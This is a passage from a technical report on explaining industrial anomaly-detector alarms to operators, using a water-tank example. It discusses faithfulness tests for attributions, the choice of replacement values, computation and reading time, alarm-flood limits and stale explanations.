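Another option is to design the system so that the words control the action. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a robot-arm method that generates several possible movements, simulates their results, and selects one that fits the written plan. In the tank, the learned model could write "Fill to 1.6 metres", and a conventional controller could carry out exactly that command, so the command would determine what V does. A reason added to the command, such as "because the price is about to rise", could still be false, since the controller does not use it.

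### What operators gain, and what safeguards they need

The best argument for using a language model is that an operator can ask it questions. FaultExplainer has a chat window where a user might ask how to prevent the last fault from happening again. The tank's operator may want to know where the manual override for V is, or what happens downstream when the inflow stops. An attribution contains neither answer, but a plant procedure may contain both, and a language model can find the right passage and put it into plain words.

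Several safeguards follow from the errors described above:

- Link each statement to the signal, value and time that support it. Software can then check the numbers against the plant's records. It cannot check the word "because" so easily. In another FaultExplainer test, the real fault was a slow drift in the chemical reaction, but o1-preview blamed a shortage of feed D and quoted the correct figure for each of the six changes.
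- Show the raw trends beside the text. A flat line for L next to an open valve lets the operator see the conflict even if the text blames F.
- Allow the answer "cause unknown". FaultExplainer asked for three causes every time, even when the selected signals did not contain the evidence. Tests should include such faults, and should also count how often the system gives up when the evidence is sufficient.
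- Supply several signals and retrieve the documents for all of them, so that one wrong ranking does not determine the whole explanation.
- Link each recommended action to the approved procedure and display the original wording, since a paraphrase can drop a step.

With these safeguards, the tank message could read: "V is open and F has risen from 9.5 to 11.5 litres a minute, but L has stayed at 0.9 metres. These readings conflict, and the cause is unknown. Close V and check the level at the tank."

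A simple template could produce this message much faster than a language model. The language model is more useful once V is closed, when the operator has time to ask questions and check the answers.

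## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A message to the operator is usually based on an attribution, which may not match what the detector computed. AvgRank and similar measures would not reveal this, because they compare an explanation with the known fault in the plant. A test of faithfulness has to compare it with the model. Testers have no known correct account of what a large network computed, so they change the model or its input and check whether the explanation is consistent with the model's resulting behavior.

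A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Randomise the model's weights, the fitted numbers that contain what it learned. The explanation should change.
2. Replace the top-ranked signals with normal values, one after another, and measure the drop in the anomaly score.
3. Do the same in a random order. The explained order should lower the score faster.
4. Add a little noise to the input and compute the explanation again. It should stay about the same.
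5. Plant a known cause, such as an offset in one signal, and see whether the explanation finds it.

Only the first step needs access to the model's parameters.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this test and illustrated it with a model that has two weights:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient explanation of this model is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation. If an explanation stays the same when the weights change, it cannot reflect what the model learned. In a deep network, the tester can randomise the weights of the layers cumulatively or one layer at a time.

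Some popular methods failed because their results did not depend on the model's parameters. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map, among them. In a plant, a method that marked every abrupt change in a signal could fail in the same way. Its explanations would look sensible for most alarms, but it would mark the same changes for an untrained detector.

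The review also describes a related test that retrains the model on shuffled labels. This test does not apply directly to an anomaly detector trained only on normal operation, because there are no labels to shuffle.

Passing the weight test is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

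In *Signal or noise?* (2026), Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues ran the test on electrocardiograms, which resemble plant data more than photographs do. They compared 12 attribution methods on a network that detects an irregular heartbeat, randomising its layers from the output backwards. The correlation between the old and new explanations fell quickly for every method, but for saliency maps, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation it did not reach zero even when the whole network was random. Part of those explanations must therefore come from the input or the network's structure.

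SmoothGrad also gave the most similar explanations across networks trained from ten random starting points, with an average correlation of 0.82. Some of that similarity may be unrelated to what the networks learned, so it does not by itself show that the explanations are reliable.

### Replacing signals in order

For a deletion test, let *s*₀ be the anomaly score at the alarm and *s*ₖ the score after the tester has replaced *k* signals. The average relative drop over *K* replacements is

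*D* = (1/*K*) × Σ (*s*₀ − *s*ₖ) / *s*₀

and the result of the test is

margin = *D*(explained order) − *D*(random order)

In an invented example, replacing signals in the explained order takes the score from 10 to 5 to 3, and replacing them in a random order takes it from 10 to 9 to 7. The explained order has relative drops of 0.5 and 0.7, so *D* is 0.6. The random order has drops of 0.1 and 0.3, so *D* is 0.2. The margin is 0.4. A margin near zero would mean the explanation did no better than chance.

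The tester should average over many random orders, because a single one may happen to be good. With three signals, a random order will match the explained order one time in six, and the tester can average over all six possible orders instead.

Researchers also compare the explanation's ranking of signals with its reverse, which starts from the signal ranked least important. This shows whether the lowest-ranked signals are really unimportant.

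An insertion test instead starts with every signal at a normal value and restores the observed values in the explained order, which should raise the score quickly. The two tests can disagree about which order is better. With the invented scores for the second tank detector, a deletion test lowers the score from 6 to 2 to 0 in the order L, F, V, and from 6 to 4 to 0 in the order F, L, V. An insertion test raises it from 0 to 1 to 4 in the order L, F, V, and from 0 to 2 to 4 in the order F, L, V. Putting L first therefore does better in the deletion test, but putting F first does better in the insertion test. The subtractive and additive counterfactuals disagreed about L and F for the same reason.

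*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) shows why a faithfulness test needs a control. Its test replaces the past readings that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the forecast changes. The explanation passes only if the change is large enough and clearly exceeds the change from replacing random and bottom-ranked readings. Even so, a random ranking passed for 7% to 17% of forecast steps, depending on the dataset. On two of the four datasets, attention weights passed less often than the random ranking.

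### Noise and planted causes

A tester can measure an explanation's stability by adding noise about as large as the sensor's own to the input, then dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. In the tank, a one-centimetre change in L shifts the first detector's predicted outflow by about 0.05 litres a minute, so the shares of F and L hardly change and the explanation is stable.

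Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation that always named F would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, because if the model reacts sharply to small changes in its input, the explanation should change too. Li and colleagues measured how strongly a forecaster's internal representation responded to such changes. The value was about 0.37 on an industrial-monitoring dataset and less than 0.02 on the other three datasets. Yet their main method had its highest pass rate in the deletion test, 99%, on the industrial-monitoring dataset.

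A tester can plant a cause by adding an artificial fault to recorded data, as Fung and colleagues did when they shifted one signal in a normal window. Mishra and colleagues added faults to single sensors and to groups of correlated sensors in data from a working blast furnace, and report that their method consistently found the faults.

*AnchorMoE* (2026) makes the search harder by adding a decoy to one of its artificial datasets. A short pattern in one signal determines the right answer, but a weak offset along another signal also depends on the answer. An explanation scores lower if it points to the offset. This is a questionable test of faithfulness because the offset is real evidence and a model may have learned to use it.

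*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) raises a similar objection to planted causes in general. A good model may need only a fraction of the planted pattern, so an explanation should not be scored lower for reporting only that fraction. A planted cause tests faithfulness only if the tester knows that the model uses it. The safest choice is a model simple enough to read, such as the first tank detector, because an engineer can check any method's explanation by hand.

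### Impossible states

Deletion tests have a serious problem in physical systems because changing one reading can make it inconsistent with the others. Suppose the tank's inlet pipe has its own flow meter, which reads 20 litres a minute while valve V is open. If a deletion test sets V to shut but leaves the meter's reading unchanged, the detector receives data showing 20 litres a minute flowing through a closed valve.

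When a tester changes a reading so that the valve and the flow conflict, the resulting state is one that the training data did not contain, as with LIME's altered copies. If the detector has learned how the valve and the flow are related, its score will probably rise. The test then measures the detector's response to a conflict that the tester created, which provides little evidence of why the alarm sounded.

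A classifier's confidence may drop sharply after minimal changes to its input. Šimić and colleagues saw a network's confidence fall from 1 to 0 in this way, whether or not the replaced parts mattered. Any ranking of the parts by importance would look excellent in such a test. Replacing the parts in the reverse order as well reveals this problem, because confidence falls at about the same speed both ways.

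Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that replacing removed data with unsuitable values can also make good explanations look useless. They tested six explanation methods on a network that classifies breast scans, and measured the network's average confidence as they removed the patches each method ranked highest. Lower scores are better. When they replaced the patches with a level of darkness that never occurs in real scans, the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they hid the patches inside the network's calculation, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. Hiding patches this way works only for networks built on attention.

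Anomaly detectors are supposed to react to impossible states, such as a level that stays constant under an open valve. A tester therefore cannot simply exclude these states, but should check whether a replacement has created a new conflict. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates how likely an altered series would be under the original data. For an alarm, a tester could compare this likelihood before and after each replacement. If the likelihood falls, the replacement has probably made the data less realistic than the fault did.

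### Choosing the replacement

The simplest replacements are constants and random noise. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses both, and calculates them either for each time step separately or for the whole series. More complex replacements come from similar periods of normal operation, a generative model or a simulator of the plant.

Which explanation passes can depend on the choice, as the table shows for the first tank detector. At the alarm, the measured outflow is 2 litres a minute above the prediction.

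| Replacement | Drop from replacing L | Drop from replacing F | Ranking that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of normal operation (L = 1.0, F = 10) | 0.5 | 1.5 | F first |
| Similar normal history (L = 1.2, F = 9.5) | 1.5 | 2.0 | F first |
| Simulator with V open since the tampering began (L = 1.32, F = 11.5) | 2.0 | 0 | L first |

The simulator calculates what instruments F and L should read. F already shows the right value, so replacing it changes nothing, while correcting L removes the whole discrepancy. The operator needs to know that L's reading is wrong, but this result comes from the simulation of the tank. An explanation that passes this test matches the simulator's result, so the test measures whether the explanation locates the wrong reading rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

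Simulators can also change too many signals at once. If the tester shuts V in the simulator, the inlet flow stops and the level begins to fall. This state is possible, but three signals have changed, so the tester cannot attribute the drop in the score to V alone. When a plant's signals depend on one another, the tester often has to choose between creating an impossible state and changing several signals.

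A generative model learns from data what realistic signals look like, so it needs no physical model of the plant. Menadjiev and colleagues used one in GRAIL, their explanation method, and scored it and twelve others with both generated and simpler replacements. The score is the same as in their industrial-sensor tests, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). On artificial data, the results reversed:

| Method | Generated replacement | Simpler replacement |
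|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 |

Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", because a method scores best when the test removes evidence the same way the method does. The conflict was milder on real electrocardiograms. GRAIL scored highest, at 0.83, when the test used generated replacements. With the simpler replacements it scored 0.37, while the other methods scored between 0.27 and 0.52.

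The generator's uncertainty estimates were wrong on the datasets where GRAIL's explanations scored highest for faithfulness, so a high score does not prove that the generated signals are realistic.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, take the replacement from the detector itself. Their autoencoder listens to an industrial wood planer for broken, stuck or uneven boards. They replace the flagged parts of a recording with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculate

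faithfulness = 1 − (error after replacement / error before replacement)

with negative results set to zero. The best score went to the error map, which flags the parts with the largest reconstruction error. But these are the parts where the recording differs most from the reconstruction that replaces them, so some of the improvement is probably built into the test.

Šimić and colleagues compared 23 replacement methods and found none that suited every network and dataset. They recommend using several and giving more weight to the suitable ones. If an explanation method outperforms others under very different replacements, the result is less likely to be an artefact of the test.

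### Correlated sensors

Suppose the tank has a second level sensor, M, which always agrees with L in normal operation. The detector raises an alarm if either reading conflicts with the outflow. An attacker has frozen both readings, and the score is, say, 10. It stays at 10 if the tester replaces only L or only M, but falls to 4 if the tester replaces both.

A test that replaces one signal at a time would indicate that neither sensor matters. A deletion test would give the same result for the rankings L, M, F and M, L, F. Both rankings pass, although a technician following them would check different sensors first.

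Now suppose the detector uses only L. An ordinary deletion test reveals this because replacing M doesn't change the detector's output. But some published tests use other models to judge an explanation. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* alters the flagged parts of the data and measures the loss of accuracy in a set of separately trained "referee" classifiers. AnchorMoE's tests include retraining a shared evaluator on the 20% of time steps that the explanation ranks highest. Both methods test whether the flagged data are informative. M is as informative as L, so an explanation that named M could pass even though the detector never uses it.

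Replacing a sensor's reading with one from similar past data can fail in the opposite direction. If the software looks for normal windows in which M also read 0.9 metres, L will have read 0.9 metres in those windows too. Replacing L's reading then changes nothing, so L appears irrelevant even though it is the only level sensor the detector uses.

With so many acceptable answers, methods can be expected to disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so better software will not remove every disagreement.

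Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence of faithfulness when the methods are closely related, because the second method adds little information to the first. In the electrocardiogram study, two closely related methods had a correlation of 0.96, while correlations between methods from different families were low.

When sensors are strongly correlated, the tester can replace the whole group's readings at once, and the display can name the group. "One of the two level sensors, or both" is less precise than a ranked list, but the test doesn't support ranking sensors within the group.

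### From an average to a single alarm

Even a well-designed test usually reports an average over many cases. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) tested explanations of a network that predicts grocery sales. Across 30 randomly chosen series, the order given by the explanation beat a random order by an average of 0.22 in the deletion test and 0.27 in the insertion test. Neither result is likely to be due to chance.

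However, the standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.44, about as large as the averages or larger. If the margins followed a bell curve, the explained order would do no better than a random one in roughly 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. Kechyn warns against assuming that the method explains every series equally well.

A good average faithfulness score does not show whether the explanation is faithful for the alarm an operator is handling. The software can check by running a deletion test on that alarm. Replacing the first five signals one at a time, in the explained order and in each of 20 random orders, takes about 105 runs of the detector, which is practical for a small model. If the explained order lowers the alarm score barely more than the random orders do, the display should leave out the ranking and show the raw trends.

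A large margin shows that the detector relied on those signals, but not that any of them is at fault.

### When someone manipulates the explanation

Errors in explanations can be deliberate as well as accidental. Sarpong and Commey report that manipulation can produce almost any attribution while barely changing the prediction. In image models, changes too small for a person to see can be enough.

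An attacker who can alter a plant's sensor readings might therefore leave the alarm unchanged but change which component the explanation names. A supplier might also prefer explanations that hide a model's reliance on a poor signal. The five steps can expose some manipulation, but a tester who uses ordinary inputs may never try the altered ones.

A plant should test the versions of the model and explanation software that it runs. Staff should also be able to check important readings without relying on the same network. An explanation that names no suspicious component is not evidence that nobody has tampered with the plant.

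### Why faithfulness and localisation need separate scores

An explanation that passes a deletion test may not have found the right component. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, examined this on artificial series. They hid a pattern in random noise, making it weaker or shorter in class 0 than in class 1, and trained networks to distinguish the two classes. They then scored three attribution methods by whether they found the pattern and by a deletion test, which compared deleting parts of the series in the explanation's order of importance with deleting them in reverse order.

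The two scores often conflicted. The attributions located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but they scored better for class 0 on the deletion test in six. For individual series, the average correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

Baer and colleagues used simple series with one signal and expected a good attribution to cover the whole pattern. A network may need only the moment when the pattern begins, so some faithful explanations may get low localisation scores. This is also a reason not to use one score in place of the other. The difference between the classes matters in a plant too, because an average over all alarms could hide poor explanations of small faults.

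The wood-planer study scored faithfulness and agreement with expert annotations separately, and a different method did best on each, which a single combined score would have hidden. A saliency map best matched the parts of the recordings that experts had marked as abnormal, while the error map scored highest on faithfulness.

Some papers discuss faithfulness but mainly measure localisation. Mishra and colleagues aim for explanations that are faithful to the detector, but their main results measure how many of the sensors labelled as the cause appear among the top-ranked signals. On SWaT, their method's top three signals included on average 54% of these sensors, compared with 39% for ShaTS and 6% for KernelSHAP. This is useful for an operator, but a developer cannot tell from it whether the explanation matches what the detector computed.

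The two scores lead to different decisions:

| | Names the faulty component | Names another component |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Operator and developer can both use it | Developer learns what the detector relies on; operator may go to the wrong place |
| Not faithful | Operator may benefit; developer gets a false picture of the detector | Neither should use it |

If explanations are faithful but identify the wrong component, as with the first tank detector, the plant may need a different detector. Explanations that identify the right component but are not faithful can still help operators diagnose problems, but operators should not use them to approve the detector.

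## Delivering an explanation in time

An explanation can be faithful to the detector and name the right component, yet still be useless because the tank has already overflowed. Three delays decide whether it arrives in time: how long the process takes to reach the point where nobody can prevent the harm, how long the software takes to compute the explanation, and how long a person takes to read it, decide and act. The explanation can change the outcome only if

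computing + reading and deciding + acting < time left in the process

### How much time the process leaves

The tank's figures below come from the earlier calculations, and the others are rough engineering values.

| System | Time left | What an explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relay on a power line | About a tenth of a second | Serve a later review |
| Car braking for a pedestrian | 1 to 2 seconds | Serve a later review |
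| Car handing control back to its driver | 5 to 10 seconds | Give a reason in a few words |
| Water tank with a false level reading | 5 to 10 minutes | Support a decision, if it is short |
| Bearing with early wear | Weeks | Support a full investigation |

A protection relay measures the current in a power line and trips a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit. The breaker usually disconnects the line before anyone could notice a warning light, let alone read an explanation. A faster explanation method would not help, because the slowest step is a person reading the explanation.

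In the tank example, too, people account for most of the response time. An adult can read the 24-word message on the requirement sheet in about six seconds. Deciding takes longer, and a field operator may need three minutes to reach valve V, so cutting the computation time from 2 seconds to half a second would hardly help.

Computing time matters more when software has to explain every new set of readings. Suppose readings arrive once a second and each explanation takes two seconds. Software that works through them in order falls steadily behind, and after ten minutes it is explaining readings five minutes old. If it skips to the newest readings each time, the explanation on the screen is never based on readings more than about four seconds old. Speed also matters on small devices and when one computer serves many machines.

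### What makes SHAP slow

For every subset of signals it samples, SHAP runs the detector once with each of its reference cases and averages the scores. So the run time is roughly

run time = subsets × reference cases × time per model call

Suppose a plant records data once a second. With 1,000 subsets, 100 reference cases and 20 microseconds a call, an explanation takes 2 seconds, which is too slow to explain each second's data. With 500 subsets and 50 reference cases, it takes half a second.

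The faster setting is less accurate. Random error in a sampled average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the number of subsets makes this error about 1.4 times as large. Using fewer reference cases can also leave out a whole mode of normal operation, such as draining a tank, and sampling more subsets will not correct that.

The number of subsets needed depends on the number of players, which is high when SHAP treats every reading in the window as a separate player. In an experiment on SWaT, *ShaTS* used a detector that reads 69 inputs over ten seconds, which makes 690 players. The SHAP library used 3,428 subsets, only about five per player. With the experiment's 500 reference cases, this requires 1.7 million model calls, which would take 34 seconds at the invented 20 microseconds per call.

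The time per call depends on the hardware and on how many cases the model processes together. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed several detectors of attacks on connected devices. One of them, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. It took 0.27 milliseconds to classify one record and 4.1 milliseconds to classify 5,000, or less than a microsecond each. Explanation software should therefore send its altered copies of the input to the model in large batches.

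### Grouping the readings

ShaTS reduces the number of players in the Shapley calculation by grouping readings first. On SWaT, it grouped the 690 readings by component (44 groups), by instant (10) or by plant stage (6). Six stages have only 64 subsets, so software could calculate each stage's Shapley value exactly.

The usual alternative is to score every reading separately with SHAP and then add up the scores for each component. *ShaTS* compared the two approaches on the 21 attacks its detector found. ShaTS ranked an attacked sensor or actuator first in 14 cases, and SHAP did so in 6. ShaTS ranked an attacked stage of the plant first in 19 cases, and SHAP in 8. In one attack on a single sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 92% of the total score, while SHAP gave it 18% and spread the rest over many others.

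However, a high share does not guarantee the right answer. In two other attacks, ShaTS assigned about 90% of the score to pump P102, but the attacker had manipulated a different pump in the same stage, along with other components.

The comparison may also overstate ShaTS's advantage. SHAP used few subsets for its many players, and the experiment did not test it with the same 44 groups, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from grouping and how much from sampling. The detector had also learned from labelled attacks, and it had probably seen other parts of the attacks in its test data, because each 1,000-second stretch supplied both training and test data.

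*ShaTS* set a one-second limit for explaining each window because SWaT records data once a second. ShaTS met the limit in most of the settings tested. SHAP missed it more often, and ran out of memory with 8,000 subsets and 320 reference cases. Longer windows slowed SHAP but hardly affected ShaTS, which had 44 players whether the window covered 2 seconds or 60. Part of this speed advantage comes from the software, since SHAP did not use the graphics card for its own share of the calculation. The localisation test used 500 reference cases, more than any of the timed settings, so the experiment does not show that one configuration achieves both the reported accuracy and the reported speed.

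Grouping makes an explanation somewhat less faithful because it no longer shows what happens inside a group. If L and V form one group called "inlet control" in the second tank detector, the group receives 4 of the 6 points and F receives 2. This hides the most useful clue, the conflict between a constant level and an open valve. Grouping each sensor's readings over time is safer, but it hides when L froze.

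### Methods made for trees

If the detector consists of decision trees, software can use TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees. It does not sample subsets, so it has no sampling error. TreeSHAP works only on trees, which do not process a time series as a sequence, so an engineer first has to summarise each window as a row of features.

Tolay found that TreeSHAP's speed also depends heavily on the kind of tree model. He trained three detectors to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic using 39 features, and each found about 97% of the attacks. Their explanations were very different in cost:

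| Detector | One explanation | 5,000 explanations | Harmless records flagged | Overlap of top five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 1.3 ms | 5.6 s | 0.97% | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 126 ms | 700.8 s | 0.23% | 0.89 |
| XGBoost | 3.3 ms | 1.5 s | 0.46% | 0.78 |

Tolay's random forest, which combines the votes of many separate trees, had 150 trees with up to 20 levels, while XGBoost had 300 with at most 8. TreeSHAP's running time grows with the depth of the trees and their number of leaves, which is probably why it took 476 times as long on the random forest. A team that chose the random forest for its low rate of false alarms would discover this slowdown only after switching on the explanations.

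The last column shows how stable the explanations were. Tolay changed a few traffic measurements slightly, kept the changes that left the prediction almost the same, and compared the five most important features before and after. A value of 1 means all five stayed the same. In the median comparison, one of XGBoost's top five features changed, while the other two models kept all five. XGBoost was the fastest to explain in bulk, but its explanations were the least stable. An administrator who looks only at the top few features could see different reasons for two nearly identical records.

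The timings come from an ordinary PC, and each figure for 5,000 explanations comes from a single run. A small gateway would be slower.

### Explaining only some of the outputs

A plant can also save time by explaining fewer outputs. On test data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, Tolay found that explaining only the predicted attacks cut the work by about half. However, missed attacks then get no explanation, because the detector has classified them as harmless.

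Explaining only the records the detector was unsure about (those with an attack probability between 40% and 60%) saved more than 99.5% of the work but covered almost none of the attacks. Many of the missed attacks fell outside this range because the detector had given them a low probability.

Tolay's third approach explains every predicted attack, plus any record classified as harmless whose attack probability exceeds a very low threshold. For XGBoost, a threshold of 0.65% covered 95% of the missed attacks and saved 23% of the work of generating explanations. At 90% coverage, the saving rose to 32%. On the original data, where about 95% of the records were attacks, the saving at 95% coverage fell below 3%.

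In most industrial plants, by contrast, nearly all data are normal. If a detector reads data once a second and raises three alarms an hour, explaining only the alarms takes three explanations an hour instead of 3,600. This doesn't make those explanations less faithful. The plant should still store the unexplained windows, because an engineer may later want to know why the detector missed something.

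### Learned explainers, caches and edge servers

A learned explainer, such as FastSHAP, is a second neural network trained in advance to output the attributions directly, so one run replaces thousands of calls to the detector. Its attributions are likely to be least faithful in unfamiliar states, and an anomaly is by definition unfamiliar. The developer also has to retrain the explainer whenever the detector changes.

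*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (Singh and Roy, 2026) describes a cache that stores explanations for reuse in networks of connected devices. It returns a stored explanation if the new input is similar to the earlier input, the prediction is the same, and the model's version has not changed. After a model update, the software can instead test the stored explanation on 15 slightly altered inputs and reuse it if it still predicts the model's outputs well enough.

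In Singh and Roy's tests, 72% of requests found a usable explanation in the cache:

| Where the explanation comes from | Average delay |
|---|---|
| The device itself | 127 ms |
| Cloud server | 95 ms |
| Edge server, no cache | 68 ms |
| Edge servers with the cache | 42 ms |

An edge server is a computer that is near the devices and has more processing power than they do. Fidelity, which measures how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, was 0.923 for the cached system and 0.945 for explanations from the cloud. Singh and Roy consider the lower fidelity acceptable, and they exclude real-time control loops from the system's intended uses.

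Software can safely reuse a cached explanation of the model when the same detector receives the same readings, but a diagnosis of the plant needs fresh evidence. Suppose the tank had an earlier alarm with L at 0.9 metres and F at 11.5 litres a minute, caused by a flow meter that read too high. Later, L sticks at 0.9 metres and the first detector receives exactly the same readings. The cached attribution is still correct because the detector does the same calculation, but a cached "flow meter fault" message would now be false.

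Moving the calculation to an edge server doesn't reduce faithfulness if the server has the same version of the model as the device. But the plant then depends on the network, which an attacker may have disrupted or a security analyst may have isolated. The device therefore needs a fallback message it can produce alone.

### A measurement from a working cold room

Small devices can sometimes produce explanations without a server. In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning for Cold-Chain Temperature*, Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026) ran a neural network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, in an experimental apple store in South Africa. The sensors reported every five minutes, and the network predicted the temperature five minutes ahead. The software computed a SHAP explanation only when the predicted temperature was outside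 −0.5 to 1 °C.

A prediction took about 555 milliseconds, of which the neural network used 228 and passing messages between programs took nearly half. SHAP added about 195 milliseconds, so prediction and explanation together took about three quarters of a second, leaving staff almost the whole five minutes to respond. This version of SHAP uses the network's gradients and 100 reference cases. The general version is slower, so these Raspberry Pi timings don't apply to it.

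The long delays came instead from power and network problems. Over 24 days of operation, the system produced no predictions for a total of 79 hours. A sensor's battery ran out, a power cable failed, and a changed network address stopped the data for more than 48 hours. A spare battery would have reduced delays in this cold room more than a faster explanation method.

The explanations mostly listed recent temperature and humidity. Taguta and colleagues do not claim that these caused the temperature to rise. They also did not test whether staff could use the information, and someone with five minutes to act probably needs to know whether a door is open.

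### How many alarms a person can handle

Guidance on alarms gives some idea of how long people need. Two widely used documents are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
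| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These figures apply to large plants with central control rooms, and smaller plants may need different ones. They come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, so a plant should check them against the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

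The target of one alarm in ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess the situation, correct it, and see the measurement begin to recover. An explanation can shorten the assessment but not the recovery. The tank overflows nine and a half minutes after its alarm, so the operator has less than the assumed ten minutes even for a single alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's safety regulator, calls for alarm settings that leave operators enough time for a defined response. Raising the alarm earlier may therefore help more than computing the explanation faster, although an early window can make the ranking less accurate.

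The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. It adds that people can sometimes handle ten alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly and only if the alarms are simple. The higher rate therefore does not apply to alarms that need a paragraph of explanation.

The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales shows how far real conditions can be from these targets. After a lightning strike upset the process, operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. If each alarm had come with a 24-word explanation and the operators had divided the alarms between them, each would have needed almost 14 minutes to read their share.

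Adding explanatory text to every alarm would make an alarm flood worse. The operator needs one message for the whole group of alarms, such as "The level, valve and outflow readings conflict". Most of the methods described so far explain one alarm at a time, so engineers have to decide in advance which alarms belong together. The display can show the message and the recommended action first, and keep the ranked signals one click away.

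A flood of alarms can also overwhelm the software that explains them. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at 25 a minute. Dutta's language model took 16 seconds per explanation, so seven copies would have to run at once to keep up.

### Before or after the action

When a system acts by itself, its designers can also choose whether the explanation comes before or after the action. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator. The automated car gave no explanation, explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or gave a reason and let the driver approve or reject the action. Drivers trusted and liked the car more when the explanation came before the action, but reported no difference in anxiety or mental workload. Greater trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it, and the ratings do not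 show whether drivers would have intervened at the right moments.

The content of an advance message matters too. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had a simulated car announce that it was about to brake, give the reason, or do both. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason. They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also felt more negatively about it.

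A system can explain an action in advance only if it selects the action early enough. A car can announce a planned lane change but not an emergency stop. The tank's learned controller has time to give an advance explanation. When the level reaches 1.1 metres, the display could announce that V will stay open past 1.2 metres because the price is about to rise. The operator would get this message about a minute before the old rule would have shut V. If the message came after the level had passed 1.2 metres, the operator might already have taken over.

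If there is no time to explain an action beforehand, the system can take a limited action and explain it while someone can still reverse it. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* proposes this for network gateways. A small, fast program blocks or slows suspicious traffic, while separate software computes the explanation. The block expires after a set time, and an administrator can lift it sooner. The design has stricter rules for critical devices such as medical monitors and industrial controllers, where even a short block could do harm. The paper reports no measurements. The approach also works only for actions that are safe to reverse, which excludes any that could cause an overflow.

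### When an explanation goes stale

An explanation describes the readings the software computed it from, so it becomes stale when those readings go out of date, which may take only a minute. Alarm engineers use "stale alarm" differently, for an alarm that stays on for a long time, such as 24 hours.

Suppose the operator closes V two minutes after the tank alarm, and the attacker then stops tampering with L. The reading jumps from 0.9 metres to the true level of about 1.5 metres. If the screen still shows "Level reading may be false. Valve open", both statements are out of date, and the operator may doubt a correct reading or wonder whether V closed.

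Explanations can also become outdated while the plant stays the same. If a developer installs a new version of the detector, the old attribution no longer describes the model in use. An explanation given in advance becomes outdated if the plan changes, for example because the electricity company moves the expensive period.

The time at which the software finished its calculation is not enough to show an explanation's age. In the cold room, an explanation computed one second ago could rely on a temperature reading that is almost five minutes old. Taguta and colleagues' software also combines the latest reading from each sensor, so the readings behind one explanation can have different ages. The display should therefore show:

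- the start and end of the input window, and the age of the oldest current reading;
- the version of the model;
- the conditions under which the message applies, such as "while V is open";
- a time after which the message expires.

The expiry time should depend on how quickly the process can change. When the alarm goes off, the tank's level is rising by about 8.5 centimetres a minute, so an explanation that is 30 seconds old is based on a level about 4 centimetres too low. Thirty seconds might be a sensible limit there, whereas an explanation of bearing wear could remain useful for days.

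Some events should make an explanation expire immediately. When V closes, the display could mark the old message "Out of date: V has closed" and request a new one. It should not replace the text while the operator is reading it. The software should keep the old message in the log for investigators.

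## What operators learn from explanations

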